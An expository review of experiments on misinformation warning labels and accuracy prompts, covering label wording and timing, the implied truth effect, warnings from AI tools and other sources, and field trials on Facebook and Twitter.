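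Without a label, participants judged false headlines somewhat or very accurate 29% of the time, compared with 19% with a "Disputed" label and 16% with "Rated false". The difference between the two labels was statistically significant on the full four-point scale. Clayton and colleagues suggest that "Disputed" may lead readers to think the platform is unsure whether the fact-checkers are right. Neither label measurably reduced participants' stated willingness to share the headlines.

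Labels with similar wording can have very different effects. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" reduced belief in false headlines from 22.0% to 18.7%, a relative reduction of 15%. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, the relative reduction for "Disputed" was 34%. The mention of fact-checkers may have contributed to the difference, but the headlines and participants also differed. Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many of their participants overlooked or did not understand the label, and participants' written comments about it support this.

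An AI-made picture can illustrate a true story, so labeling it as AI-made doesn't show whether the story is true. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, using images that were both AI-made and misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for "False" and 0.27 for "Manipulated" (the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" could have been due to chance). The "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. Readers seem to treat a picture's origin as a clue to whether the claim is true. This helped them here because every image was misleading, but Wittenberg and colleagues cite another study in which marking headlines as AI-generated reduced belief in true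 headlines as well as false ones, because people assumed that AI had made up the whole story.

### Before, during or after reading

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, tested when a label works best. Across two experiments, 2,683 people read and rated 18 true and 18 false headlines. One group saw the tag "true" or "false" just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after rating the headline. A comparison group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

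Tags shown after the headline reduced mistakes a week later by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside it by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand made little difference, raising mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reducing them by 5.7% in the other. The weak effect of early tags is surprising, because a reader who already knows that a story is false has no belief to undo. Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and the correction, then forget the correction. A tag shown after people have made up their minds works like feedback on a test answer, which they tend to remember.

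The advantage of showing tags after the headlines came mostly from the true headlines. For false headlines, tags shown afterwards and tags shown alongside did not differ significantly in how much they reduced belief. A platform that labels only false posts would therefore gain less from delaying its labels than the 25.3% figure suggests. People scrolling through a feed also may not form a firm opinion of each headline, which would leave little for a later label to correct.

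Even when people see the label and the headline together, the benefit fades. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that, in a study that followed people for two weeks, warnings about fake news helped briefly before political bias returned. This fits the earlier finding that a label protects people against a repeated claim only if they remember the label.

### Who issues the warning

Horne tested whether readers care who has judged a post to be false. In the study, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each saw eight posts, four of them false, and rated how much they trusted the information and how likely they were to share it. Depending on the group, the warnings on the false posts came from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool, and one group saw no warnings.

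Horne converted the answers to a scale from −1 (complete distrust, or extremely unlikely to share) to 1. The table shows how far each warning lowered the ratings of false posts. The last column gives the effect on trust, in standard deviations, only for people who distrusted news organisations.

| Source of the warning | Fall in trust | Fall in willingness to share | Effect on trust among people who distrust the news |
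|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.160 | 0.068 | 0.47 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.127 | 0.072 | 0.21 |
| Other users | 0.117 | 0.045 (not significant) | 0.20 |
| The platform | 0.108 | 0.070 | Not significant |

All four warnings reduced trust, but the effects were small. The AI tool's warning reduced trust more than warnings from the platform or other users, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after Horne adjusted for the number of comparisons. Willingness to share false posts was already close to the bottom of the scale without warnings, so it could not fall much. An earlier experiment by other researchers found that fact-checkers' warnings discouraged sharing the most and AI warnings the least.

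The clearest difference was among people who distrusted news organisations, who responded more than twice as strongly to the AI tool as to fact-checkers, perhaps because they associate fact-checkers with journalists. People who trusted the news responded about equally to all four. But every warning in the experiment was correct, so participants never saw the AI tool make a mistake. Horne notes that people tend to trust an algorithm less after seeing it get something wrong, so this advantage might not last on a real platform.

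### When unlabelled posts seem truer

Labels on some posts can also affect belief in unlabeled ones. Readers who see that a platform labels false stories may think somebody has checked the unlabeled stories and found nothing wrong. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans from Mechanical Turk rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. A randomly chosen group saw a "Disputed" label on six of the false headlines, and the others saw no labels. In the second experiment, 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online said whether they would consider sharing 16 true and 16 false headlines. Some of them saw the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the pictures on 12 of the false headlines.

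| Headlines | Rated accurate (first experiment) | Would consider sharing (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| False, seen by people who saw no labels | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| False, with a label | 18.7% | 16.1% |
| False, unlabelled among labelled ones | 22.9% | 36.2% |
| True, seen by people who saw no labels | 53.0% | 40.9% |
| True, unlabelled among labelled ones | 54.2% | 44.5% |

Labels reduced belief in the headlines that carried them and slightly increased belief in unlabeled headlines, whether true or false. For unlabeled false headlines, belief rose by less than one percentage point, while willingness to share them rose by more than six points.

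Pennycook and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable inference, and a simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability p of being true, and that fact-checkers have examined a share c of all headlines and label every false one they find. The headline has no label. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now believe it with probability

p / (1 − c(1 − p))

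If readers think fact-checkers examine some headlines and label the false ones, the absence of a label should make them more confident that a headline is true. A reader who starts at 30% should move to 46% if they think fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, but only to 32% if they think fact-checkers examine a tenth.

If fact-checkers also label the true headlines they examine, a missing label means only that nobody has examined the headline, and the reader should stay at 30%. Pennycook and colleagues tested this in the second experiment by showing a third group "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the true headlines as well as "FALSE" stamps on 12 of the false ones. The increase disappeared, and this group was willing to share 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines, slightly less than the 29.8% among people who saw no labels. The group who saw only "FALSE" stamps also more often thought that somebody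 had checked and verified the unlabelled headlines (38% of them, compared with 16%).

However, "TRUE" labels made people less willing to share true headlines that had no label (35.2%, compared with 40.9% among people who saw no labels at all). Fact-checkers would also have to spend part of their time confirming accurate stories.

### The break-even point

The implied truth effect is small, but it could apply to many more posts than the labels do. Suppose a platform labels a share s of its false posts. Belief falls by x percentage points on those posts and rises by y points on the remaining share, 1 − s. The average change in belief across all false posts is

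(1 − s)y − sx

Labels reduce average belief in false posts when this is negative, which means that sx must be greater than (1 − s)y. Solving for s gives

s > y / (x + y)

In the first experiment, labels lowered belief in the labeled false posts by 3.3 points (from 22.0 to 18.7) and raised belief in the unlabeled ones by 0.9 (from 22.0 to 22.9). Average belief in false posts therefore stays the same if the platform labels 21% of them (0.9 / 4.2). If it labels half, average belief falls by 1.2 points. If it labels a tenth, average belief rises by about half a point. For sharing, the drop was 13.7 points and the rise was 6.4, so the break-even share is 32%.

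Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at about a third because the rise on unlabelled headlines was roughly a third of the fall on labelled ones. But with that ratio, the formula gives a threshold of a quarter, since the two effects cancel out when there are three unlabelled false posts for every labelled one.

The formula treats y as fixed, but y probably shrinks when labels are rare. Pennycook and colleagues labelled half of the false headlines in one experiment and three-quarters in the other. In the second, they also told participants that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, which encouraged them to draw conclusions from a missing label. In the simplified model, readers who fully accept the labels and correctly estimate the share of posts that fact-checkers examine always believe false posts less on average. If fact-checkers examine a tenth of all posts and readers know it,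 average belief in false posts falls from 30% to 29%. If readers wrongly think fact-checkers examine half, average belief rises to about 42%. The danger therefore comes mainly from readers who overestimate how much fact-checkers examine.

Counting posts may also be misleading, because some reach far more people than others. The important measure is the share of views of false posts that include a label. A platform can raise this share by checking the most popular stories first. Delays lower it, because if a label takes three days to appear, most of the story's audience may have already seen the story without one.

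The formula also leaves out true posts, which gain from the implied truth effect too. Discernment is average belief in true posts minus average belief in false ones. In the first experiment, belief in true headlines rose by 1.2 points, more than the 0.9-point rise for unlabelled false ones. On those figures, labels would improve discernment at any level of coverage. Sharing of true headlines rose by 3.6 points, which lowers the break-even coverage for sharing from 32% to about 14%.

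Clayton and colleagues found no statistically significant implied truth effect. But their estimates were about as large as those in an earlier version of Pennycook and colleagues' paper, and their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. So there is probably a small effect on belief. The effect on sharing was larger, but it comes from an experiment that encouraged participants to infer that unlabeled headlines were true.

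### What happens to belief in true news

General warnings make people doubt true news, but labels on particular posts do not seem to. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants a message modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. It lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale, and ratings of true ones by 0.12. Discernment did not improve and may have got slightly worse. The general warning also did not make the labels on particular headlines more effective.

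In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with other measures. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts each on a mock Facebook page, then asked them to judge a set of true and false claims. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips on spotting misleading news, or news coverage of misinformation. The researchers used a comparison group to measure how much each kind of post changed people's ratings.

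Most of these posts reduced belief in false claims in the United States, and the fact-checks did so in Poland too. Most also reduced belief in true claims in both countries. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant, perhaps because few participants were over 55. Only the fact-checks in the United States clearly improved participants' ability to tell true claims from false ones, and one kind of news coverage in Poland made it worse.

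Hoes and colleagues had hoped that fact-checks would do less harm if they focused on the claim instead of the politician who made it. In the United States, only fact-checks focused on the politician significantly increased doubt about true claims, while in Poland only those focused on the claim did. Fact-checkers therefore can't tell from this experiment which version to use.

These results do not apply directly to warning labels, because a label judges the post that carries it, while the posts in this experiment discussed misinformation in general or corrected other claims. When Pennycook and colleagues labelled false headlines, belief in true ones went up. The American effects had disappeared when Hoes and colleagues surveyed people again a week later, so doubt caused by one message may be harmless, though people who see such messages every day might not have time to recover. Pfänder and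 Altay found that people already doubt true news too much, so even a small increase in doubt would be unwelcome.

### What people say and what they believe

The main objection to all these experiments is that a label may change people's answers without changing their beliefs. People may give the answer they think the researcher wants. They may also avoid endorsing a labelled headline because they worry about their reputation, as Martel and Rand themselves suggest.

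One reply is that labels still have an effect after they are removed. Brashier and colleagues asked for ratings a week later, without tags, and people who had seen tags alongside the headlines still believed the false ones less than the comparison group did. Some may have remembered the tags and answered accordingly, but remembering that a claim is false is much of what it means to disbelieve it. However, the tags reduced mistakes by only 8.6%. That figure covers mistakes about both true and false headlines, so it is not directly comparable with the immediate 27.6% fall in belief that Martel and Rand found, but it suggests that much of the immediate effect fades.

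Researchers can also make the purpose of a study harder to guess. Wittenberg and colleagues gave participants an unrelated task between the labelled post and the question about belief, and labels of all kinds still reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. The task reduces the pressure to give the expected answer but doesn't remove it, because participants had seen the label shortly before.

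In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people in Britain to read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video, in which a supposed witness accused a politician of being the driver. Some of them first read a warning that the video was a deepfake and that its content was likely to be false. The researchers mixed questions about the politician's guilt with unrelated ones and asked people to describe the accident in their own words.

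The warning made people less likely to blame the politician, but those who had read it still thought the politician guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. Someone who was only trying to please the researchers would presumably have ignored the video altogether, so the result suggests that the warned viewers had partly changed their minds. It also shows that a warning does not restore the beliefs people would have had without seeing the false claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

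Clayton and colleagues report that other researchers have found limited and inconsistent evidence of demand effects in survey experiments. Their own results also suggest that these effects were limited, because labels reduced accuracy ratings but not stated willingness to share, and a participant trying to please the researchers would probably have changed both answers. Still, effects measured immediately are likely to overstate how much people's beliefs change, particularly when the question appears directly below the label.

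### Flagging and liking in a trial with cancer patients

Studies that observe behavior avoid some of these problems. *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation* (Lazard, Avendaño-Galdamez and colleagues, October 2026) recruited 294 American adults who had had cancer or had cared for someone with it. Over five sessions, participants scrolled through feeds of 80 posts on a simulated social media platform. Each feed contained two posts with false claims about cancer treatment, such as miracle cures, which oncologists had checked beforehand.

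One group saw a notice on each false post saying that someone had flagged it as false and potentially harmful, and that readers could click a flag to report it. A second group saw the same notice plus the number of people who had already flagged the post, always 47 or 48, and read that the platform would remove a post for checking after 50 flags. A third group saw no notices.

Participants flagged 38% of the false posts when the notice included the number of people, 26% with the plain notice and 12% with no notice. The difference between the two kinds of notice could have been due to chance. Participants liked 3% of the false posts with the number, 1% with the plain notice and 10% with no notice, although the size of this effect varied between sessions. The notices did not lead participants to click "dislike" more often.

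Participants rarely flagged posts that offered support to patients and contained no false claims (5 times out of 1,020). The trial is good evidence that notices can get people to report false posts without reporting harmless ones nearby. But the notice asked readers to click the flag, so some may have just followed the instruction. Lazard and colleagues did not measure belief, and people may have flagged miracle cures they never believed in or scrolled past ones they did believe.

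## What accuracy prompts do to sharing and belief

An accuracy prompt asks people to judge whether a headline is accurate. Unlike a warning label, it doesn't give them a verdict they may not have known, so they learn nothing about the other posts in their feed. If the prompt changes what they share, they must already have had the knowledge they needed and not been using it.

### The inattention theory

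Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist, and David Rand, who studies decision-making at MIT, argue that people share false news because social media draws their attention away from accuracy, even though most want to share accurate news and can often recognise false news. Pennycook and colleagues suggest two ways this might happen. Platforms immediately show how many people liked a post, which makes users think about approval. News also appears among baby photos and animal videos, where accuracy hardly matters, so people may get out of the habit of asking whether something is true.

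A simplified version of the theory can be written as an equation. Let m be the probability that accuracy comes to mind when someone decides whether to share a headline. Let s₁ be the probability that they share it if they do think about accuracy, and s₀ the probability if they don't. Then

P(share) = m·s₁ + (1 − m)·s₀

If a prompt raises m by an amount Δ and changes nothing else, sharing changes by Δ(s₁ − s₀). Suppose that a reader would share a far-fetched headline 40% of the time without thinking about accuracy and 10% of the time after thinking about it, and that accuracy comes to mind on 30% of occasions. The reader shares the headline 31% of the time. A prompt that raises m from 30% to 40% lowers this to 28%, a relative reduction of about a tenth. (These numbers are invented.)

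The equation also implies that a prompt should fail when a reader thinks a false headline is true. In that case, s₁ will be no lower than s₀, and a reminder will do nothing or even encourage sharing. The effect should therefore depend on how accurate a headline seems, whether or not it is true. Belief should barely change, because the prompt only makes people use a judgement they would have made if asked.

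### The founding experiments

In March 2020, Pennycook and colleagues tested a prompt on 856 American users of Facebook or Twitter. A randomly chosen group first judged whether one politically neutral headline, unrelated to COVID-19, was accurate. The researchers said this was for a pretest so that participants would not connect it with the main task. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely they were to share each of the 30 COVID-19 headlines from the researchers' first experiment that month.

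People who had not seen the prompt were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones, with a gap of 0.05 standard deviations that could have been due to chance. Among those who had seen it, the gap was 0.14 standard deviations. The paper describes this as discernment 2.8 times as high, which is correct, but the ratio is large mainly because the gap without the prompt was so close to zero.

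Accuracy ratings that another group of people had already given the 30 headlines correlated at 0.76 with the prompt's effect on sharing each one. The prompt raised sharing most for headlines that seemed true and lowered it most for those that seemed false, as the theory predicts.

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, reported three similar experiments on political headlines, two with Mechanical Turk workers and one with a sample closer to the American public. In all three, the accuracy prompt reduced willingness to share false headlines. They also sent private messages containing a prompt to Twitter users who had been sharing links to low-quality news sites, and the quality of the news those users shared afterwards improved. But messages from strangers are unusual on Twitter, so this trial could not show what would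 happen if a platform sent prompts to everybody.

### Twenty experiments pooled

Pennycook and Rand combined all 20 relevant experiments that their group had completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants in total, and analysed each one in the same way. They included the 11 unpublished ones, so selective publication cannot have inflated the result.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share a false headline was 0.341 without a prompt and 0.309 with one, a relative reduction of about 10%. Willingness to share true headlines hardly changed (0.396 without a prompt and 0.404 with one). Sharing discernment rose by 72%, again from a very low base. In absolute terms, willingness to share false headlines fell by about 0.03 and discernment rose by about 0.04.

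The most common of the pooled prompts, the question about one headline, reduced willingness to share false headlines by 8.2%. Other prompts asked how important it was to share only accurate news, told people that most others thought it important, showed a 30-second video, or gave short tips for spotting false news. Experiments that repeated the headline question or combined it with other prompts found a reduction of 16.5%, although they also differed from the rest in other ways. In experiments that are part of the pool, Epstein, Berinsky and colleagues (2021) compared several prompts to find out which best directed attention to accuracy (*Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*).

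Tips for spotting false news fit the inattention theory less well than other accuracy prompts do, because they also teach people something. If people share differently after reading that false headlines often use capital letters, the change could come from new knowledge as well as from attention.

The effect on discernment was larger among older, more reflective and more attentive participants. It was also larger on Mechanical Turk than in samples closer to the general public, where it was still clearly present. The effect was smaller in experiments where participants were much more willing to share the true headlines than the false ones even without a prompt.

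### Sixteen countries

Nearly all of these participants were American, but *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* tested 34,286 social media users from around the world. Each saw 10 true and 10 false headlines about COVID-19. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the other three said which they would share. Of those three, one group first judged the accuracy of an unrelated headline, one first read four tips, and one did neither.

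In every country, people distinguished true from false headlines better when they judged accuracy than when they decided what to share. The accuracy prompt reduced willingness to share false headlines by 9.4% overall, close to the pooled figure. It improved sharing discernment about twice as much as the tips did, but participants in every country rated the tips as more helpful, so a platform that relied on user ratings would probably choose the less effective option.

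The effect of the prompt varied a good deal between countries and was largest where people's sharing lagged furthest behind their judgement, with a correlation of 0.76. Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, because the researchers measured both the lag and the effect against the same comparison group of about 540 people per country. If that group happened to share unusually badly in one country, both would look large there.

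The pattern across headlines is better evidence, because separate participants had rated the headlines for accuracy. The less accurate a headline seemed to them, the more the prompt reduced sharing of it, with a correlation of 0.91 across 45 headlines. This also means that a reminder to consider accuracy cannot help with a false claim that most people accept, and acceptance varies by country. Participants in India believed false headlines more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom.

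### Reminders and flags in Kenya and Nigeria

Participants in the 16 countries answered an ordinary survey. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, instead recruited people through Facebook adverts and interviewed them in Facebook Messenger, where many people already exchange posts like those in the study. A chatbot showed them true and false posts about preventing and treating COVID-19 and asked whether they wanted to share each one, either publicly on their timeline or privately.

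In the first stage, 4,761 people each received one of 40 treatment combinations, and an algorithm increasingly assigned participants to treatments that had worked for similar people earlier in the study. The researchers then tested the most promising treatments on 10,531 new people, so that chance results from the first stage would not inflate the estimates.

| Treatment | Change in willingness to share false posts (points, from 46.6%) | Change for true posts (points, from 67.9%) |
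|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| Facebook's tips for spotting false news | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Fact-checkers' flag on each false post | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Links to related articles beside each false post | +0.8 | −1.0 |

Only the first figure, a relative reduction of 4.9%, was statistically significant. The result for flags is surprising, given how well labels work in American experiments. A fall as large as the American average would have been more than 11 points here, far outside the margin of error. The researchers point out that most studies of fact-checks have measured belief rather than sharing, and a flag may persuade people that a post is false without stopping them from sharing it.

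Offer-Westort and colleagues also tried to predict which people would respond better to the prompt and which to the tips. The prompt seemed to work better for about four-fifths of participants. The rest were less used to digital technology, slightly older and more likely to support the governing party, and they were willing to share 55.5% of false posts after the prompt but only 49.0% after the tips. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that some people share falsehoods because they do not know how to spot them, which a reminder does not teach.

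### An independent replication

Pennycook, Rand or their close collaborators ran most of the early experiments. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden independently repeated the COVID-19 experiment in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021), using the original materials and a few updated headlines that the original researchers supplied. They agreed in advance to recruit about 700 people, and more only if the first round failed to replicate the original result.

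In the replication, the prompt had no detectable effect on sharing discernment among the first 701 participants. With 882 more participants, the effect in the combined sample was statistically significant but about half the original size. Discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, compared with 2.8 times in the first study. The researchers did not adjust for having tested the data twice, which makes a false positive more likely, and a second statistical method gave only weak evidence of an effect.

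The prompted groups in both studies had a discernment score of 0.14 standard deviations, but the unprompted group scored 0.10 in the replication and 0.05 in the original. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become more alert to false claims about COVID-19 as the pandemic went on, which would reduce the effect of a prompt.

The replication's result is much closer to the rest of the evidence when only false headlines are counted. Average willingness to share them fell from 3.04 to 2.89 on the six-point scale. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, that is a fall of about 7%, compared with 8.2% for the same kind of prompt in the pooled experiments. The original study probably found an unusually large effect by chance, as the typical effect in these experiments is small.

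Roozenbeek and colleagues also noticed that the original researchers had registered a prediction that the prompt would reduce sharing of false headlines. In the original study, it instead increased sharing of true ones. Both patterns raise discernment, but the published article did not mention the prediction. The later experiments mostly found the predicted drop in sharing of false headlines.

### Republicans and Democrats

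Roozenbeek and colleagues found a significant effect of the accuracy prompt among Democrats but not among Republicans. This is weaker evidence of a party difference than it sounds, because the estimate for Republicans was positive but uncertain, and in a direct comparison the difference between the parties could have been due to chance. Other critics had argued that the prompts do not work on Republicans at all, which would matter a great deal in the United States, where conservatives share more false news.

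The two sides settled part of the dispute by collaborating on the 2024 paper *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They combined 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and agreed on the analysis before running it. There are many defensible ways to define a Republican, exclude inattentive participants and group the prompts, so they ran and reported 70 versions of the analysis.

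Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis, which ruled out the strongest form of the criticism. In half of the versions, the prompts worked significantly better among Democrats or liberals. This difference appeared for the prompt that asks people to judge a single headline, which one team had chosen in advance as its critical test, but it was not consistent across other prompts, definitions of party, or rules for excluding participants.

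The teams therefore agreed that prompts help Republicans, but still disagreed about whether they help Republicans less than Democrats. The inattention theory is consistent with a modest difference. If Republicans in these experiments found the false headlines more plausible than Democrats did, thinking about accuracy would do less to discourage them from sharing. Under a motivated account, the same difference would arise because some people care more about supporting their side.

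### Adverts on Facebook and Twitter

In all of these surveys, people knew that researchers were watching when they said what they would share. The trials in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* recorded what people actually shared, and the prompts were adverts that users could scroll past like any others.

A research team at Meta ran the Facebook trial on 33 million American users over three weeks in early 2023. For a randomly chosen half, the team replaced about three adverts per user with prompts. Some gave tips for thinking critically before sharing, some were a nine-second video encouraging people to check for accuracy, and some came from a mixture that included a poll and the statement that 88% of Americans think it important that news is accurate. The team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own software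 had flagged it.

In the hour after the first prompt, 1.8% fewer users shared any misinformation than in the comparison group. The whole effect came from the 6.5% of users who had shared some in the previous week. Among them, the number of sharers fell by 2.6%. The paper reports this as 5.7 fewer sharers per 10,000 of these users, out of about 220 who would otherwise have shared something flagged in that hour, though its methods section describes a conversion that would make both the 5.7 and the 220 ten times smaller. Users did not share significantly fewer other posts. Over the full three weeks, the prompts had no detectable effect on misinformation sharing.

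The Twitter trial, run by a university team, used far more prompts. Between October 2021 and April 2022, the researchers bought adverts that showed users about three prompts a day for at least eight days. The prompts came from 50 different videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. Users in the treatment group shared 3.7% less low-quality content than those in the comparison group. Twitter delivered the adverts to only about 60% of the selected users, and the rest can't have responded to adverts they never saw. Among users who saw at least one, the estimated reduction was therefore larger, at 6.3%, which is roughly 3.7% divided by 0.6.

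Published accounts give different numbers of Twitter users because the trial was really four experiments.

| Users the researchers selected | Number | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who had recently shared links to low-quality sites | 32,888 | 8 days |
| Mostly Canadians who had posted hashtags from a protest against vaccine rules | 23,833 | 22 days |
| Americans who had recently posted about the "deep state" | 19,042 | 9 days |
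| Americans who had shared low-quality links, but not recently | 81,290 | 12 days |

The first three experiments had a combined sample of 75,763, the figure in the paper's summary, and all four had 157,053. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) gives the sample as over 157,000 alongside the reduction of up to 6.3%, but that reduction comes from the first three experiments only. In the fourth, users who received prompts shared slightly more low-quality content, though the difference could have been due to chance. Across all four, the reduction was 0.8% and was not statistically significant.

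Leaving out the largest experiment would normally be suspicious. The researchers defend this by arguing that a reminder cannot stop people from sharing something they weren't going to share. The Facebook trial supports this argument, because its prompts also affected only recent sharers, but the headline result still depends on accepting it.

A separate weakness of the Canadian experiment is that its main outcome was how often people shared hashtags associated with the protest, which someone can do without saying anything false. The researchers report similar results when they counted links to low-quality sites instead, but those links are also a rough measure because such sites publish true stories too.

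### Why 10% and 2.6% can both be right

The survey and field figures answer different questions, which explains much of the gap between them.

| Evidence | Relative fall | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pooled survey experiments | 10% | Stated willingness to share false headlines |
| Survey in 16 countries | 9.4% | The same |
| Independent replication, all participants | About 7% | The same |
| Chatbot survey in Kenya and Nigeria | 4.9% | Stated willingness to share false posts |
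| Twitter, recent sharers who saw an advert | 6.3% | Low-quality posts actually shared |
| Twitter, all recent sharers selected | 3.7% | The same |
| Facebook, recent sharers | 2.6% | People who shared anything flagged, in one hour |

Every survey participant sees the prompt, whereas many social media users scroll past a prompt shown as an advert. Surveys also use headlines that fact-checkers have clearly refuted, so the researchers know which ones are false. On a platform, some of the posts that software flags will be true, and many of the false ones will be believable to the people who share them. According to the theory, a prompt has no effect on the sharing of those believable false posts.

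Suppose a prompt reduces sharing of obviously false posts by 10% among users who notice it, but only half of users do. The average effect is then 5%. If sharers would recognise only half of the flagged posts as false, the effect falls to 2.5%, close to the Facebook result. Spillover from treated users to their untreated friends further narrows the measured difference between the two groups.

This reconciles the figures but does not prove that the survey effect is real. The same gap would appear if half of the 10% came from participants trying to look responsible. The field trials do show that prompts change what some people actually share, though by a few per cent at most when shown as adverts. The researchers compare this with other online advertising, where the median campaign in one large collection raised purchases and similar outcomes by 5%. They expect pop-ups that users cannot ignore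 to have a larger effect, though users would presumably like them less.

A small reduction in sharing could have a larger total effect, because a post that one person does not share reaches fewer people who might have passed it on. Neither trial measured this additional effect.

### How quickly the effect fades

The researchers disagree about how long the effect of one prompt lasts within a survey. In eight of the pooled experiments, the effect on discernment was somewhat larger for the first four headlines, but it lasted to the end of sessions of 20 to 30 headlines. Roozenbeek and colleagues found signs that it was concentrated in the first few headlines, and they note that similar reminder effects in other psychology experiments vanish within seconds. Neither team could confidently detect a steady decline.

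Sessions of this kind last only minutes, so the Facebook trial is more useful. A prompt reduced sharing over the next hour, but three prompts in three weeks made no detectable difference overall. The two results are compatible. If a user spends ten hours on Facebook in three weeks and sees three prompts that each work for an hour, the prompts affect at most three of those ten hours. A 2.6% reduction during those hours averages out to at most 0.8% over the three weeks, which is hard to distinguish from no effect even in a very large trial.

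People might also stop noticing frequent prompts. The Twitter trial showed no sign of this over campaigns of 8 to 22 days, perhaps because the videos kept changing. The researchers counted posts by the day, so they could not tell whether each prompt's effect lasted or wore off within a few hours until the next prompt renewed it.

### Effects on belief

The theory predicts that accuracy prompts will have little effect on belief, but surveys can hardly test this because asking people to rate accuracy is itself a prompt. *Combating misinformation* compared nine interventions and measured both belief and sharing in the same setting. Its 33,233 American participants saw true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. Many of the interventions improved discernment when people judged accuracy, and many improved it when they decided what to share.

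This does not show that a reminder alone changes belief. Researchers counter misinformation with interventions such as debunking, tips, and inoculation, which warns people about a misleading technique before they meet it, and all of these give people information. Since interventions that work in different ways can improve judgements of accuracy, some mistakes about news must come from a lack of knowledge or skill, as the results from Kenya and Nigeria also suggest.

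A prompt might still affect belief by leading people to think for longer. In experiments, giving people time to reconsider headlines lowered their belief in false ones. In a survey after the Facebook trial, people who had received prompts reported thinking more about whether posts were accurate. But the survey did not ask them to judge particular claims, so it is unclear whether thinking more changed what they believed.

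Accuracy prompts can also reduce belief indirectly. People who see a false headline twice are more likely to believe it, so a prompt that stops one person from sharing it can keep someone else from seeing it again. The benefit is probably small. If a second sighting raises belief from 30% to 36%, and prompts spare 10% of people that second sighting, average belief falls by 0.6 percentage points. If prompts spare only 2.6% of people, it falls by less than 0.2 points.

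### People who know that a story is false

The psychologist Daniel Effron and colleagues point out that some people share stories they recognise as false. Inattention cannot explain this behaviour, and reminding these people about accuracy gives them no new information.

People might share a story they don't believe to mock or correct it, although the 16-country study cites Twitter data suggesting that this is fairly rare. Others may want to hurt political opponents or cause trouble, or may not think it very wrong to share a falsehood. The 16-country study also cites evidence that seeing a false claim makes sharing it seem more ethical, so repetition could encourage sharing without changing belief.

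In the 2021 research on inattention, an estimated 16% of the sharing of false headlines came from people who knew the headlines were false, and the rest came from inattention or honest mistakes. This estimate is based on survey participants, who may behave better in front of a researcher. Their motives could also be quite different from those of the small minority who share misinformation. In Facebook's trial, 93.5% of users had shared none in the previous week, even though Facebook deliberately included many repeat sharers.

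The effect is also small enough to allow other explanations. In the COVID-19 experiments of 2020, the gap between true and false headlines was 0.66 standard deviations when people judged accuracy and 0.05 when they decided what to share without a prompt. The prompt raised the sharing gap to 0.14, which closes about 15% of the difference. Pennycook and Rand can argue that judging one headline is a weak reminder and that stronger reminders would close more of it, while a critic can argue that the remaining 85% exists because people share for reasons unrelated to forgetting about accuracy.

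Prompts often contain a moral message, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. Butler, Prike and Ecker (2024), in *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence*, told participants that spreading misinformation is widely considered wrong and that more than 80% of American adults think it very important to share only accurate content, then asked them to judge a headline. People who received this message shared fewer false posts, but the cause could have been guilt or concern for reputation rather than attention.

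In the pooled experiments, the question about one headline, which mentions no moral rule, reduced willingness to share false headlines by 8.2%. Prompts without that question, many of which appealed to what people value or what others approve of, reduced it by 11.0%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different headlines and participants, but attention seems to account for most of the effect. In Kenya and Nigeria, people were less willing to share false posts publicly than privately, which suggests that they also care about being seen to share them.

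### Habit and reward

Gizem Ceylan and Wendy Wood attribute much of the sharing of false claims to habit. Platforms reward posts with likes and new followers, and people who often receive these rewards may come to share whatever looks likely to earn more, with little thought about what it says. On this account, the remedy is to change what platforms reward, because a reminder about accuracy leaves the habit in place.

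The habit account overlaps with the inattention theory, since Pennycook and colleagues also say that likes distract people. The two accounts differ over how easily a person can stop. If sharing is a strong habit, reminders should work least on the people who share most.

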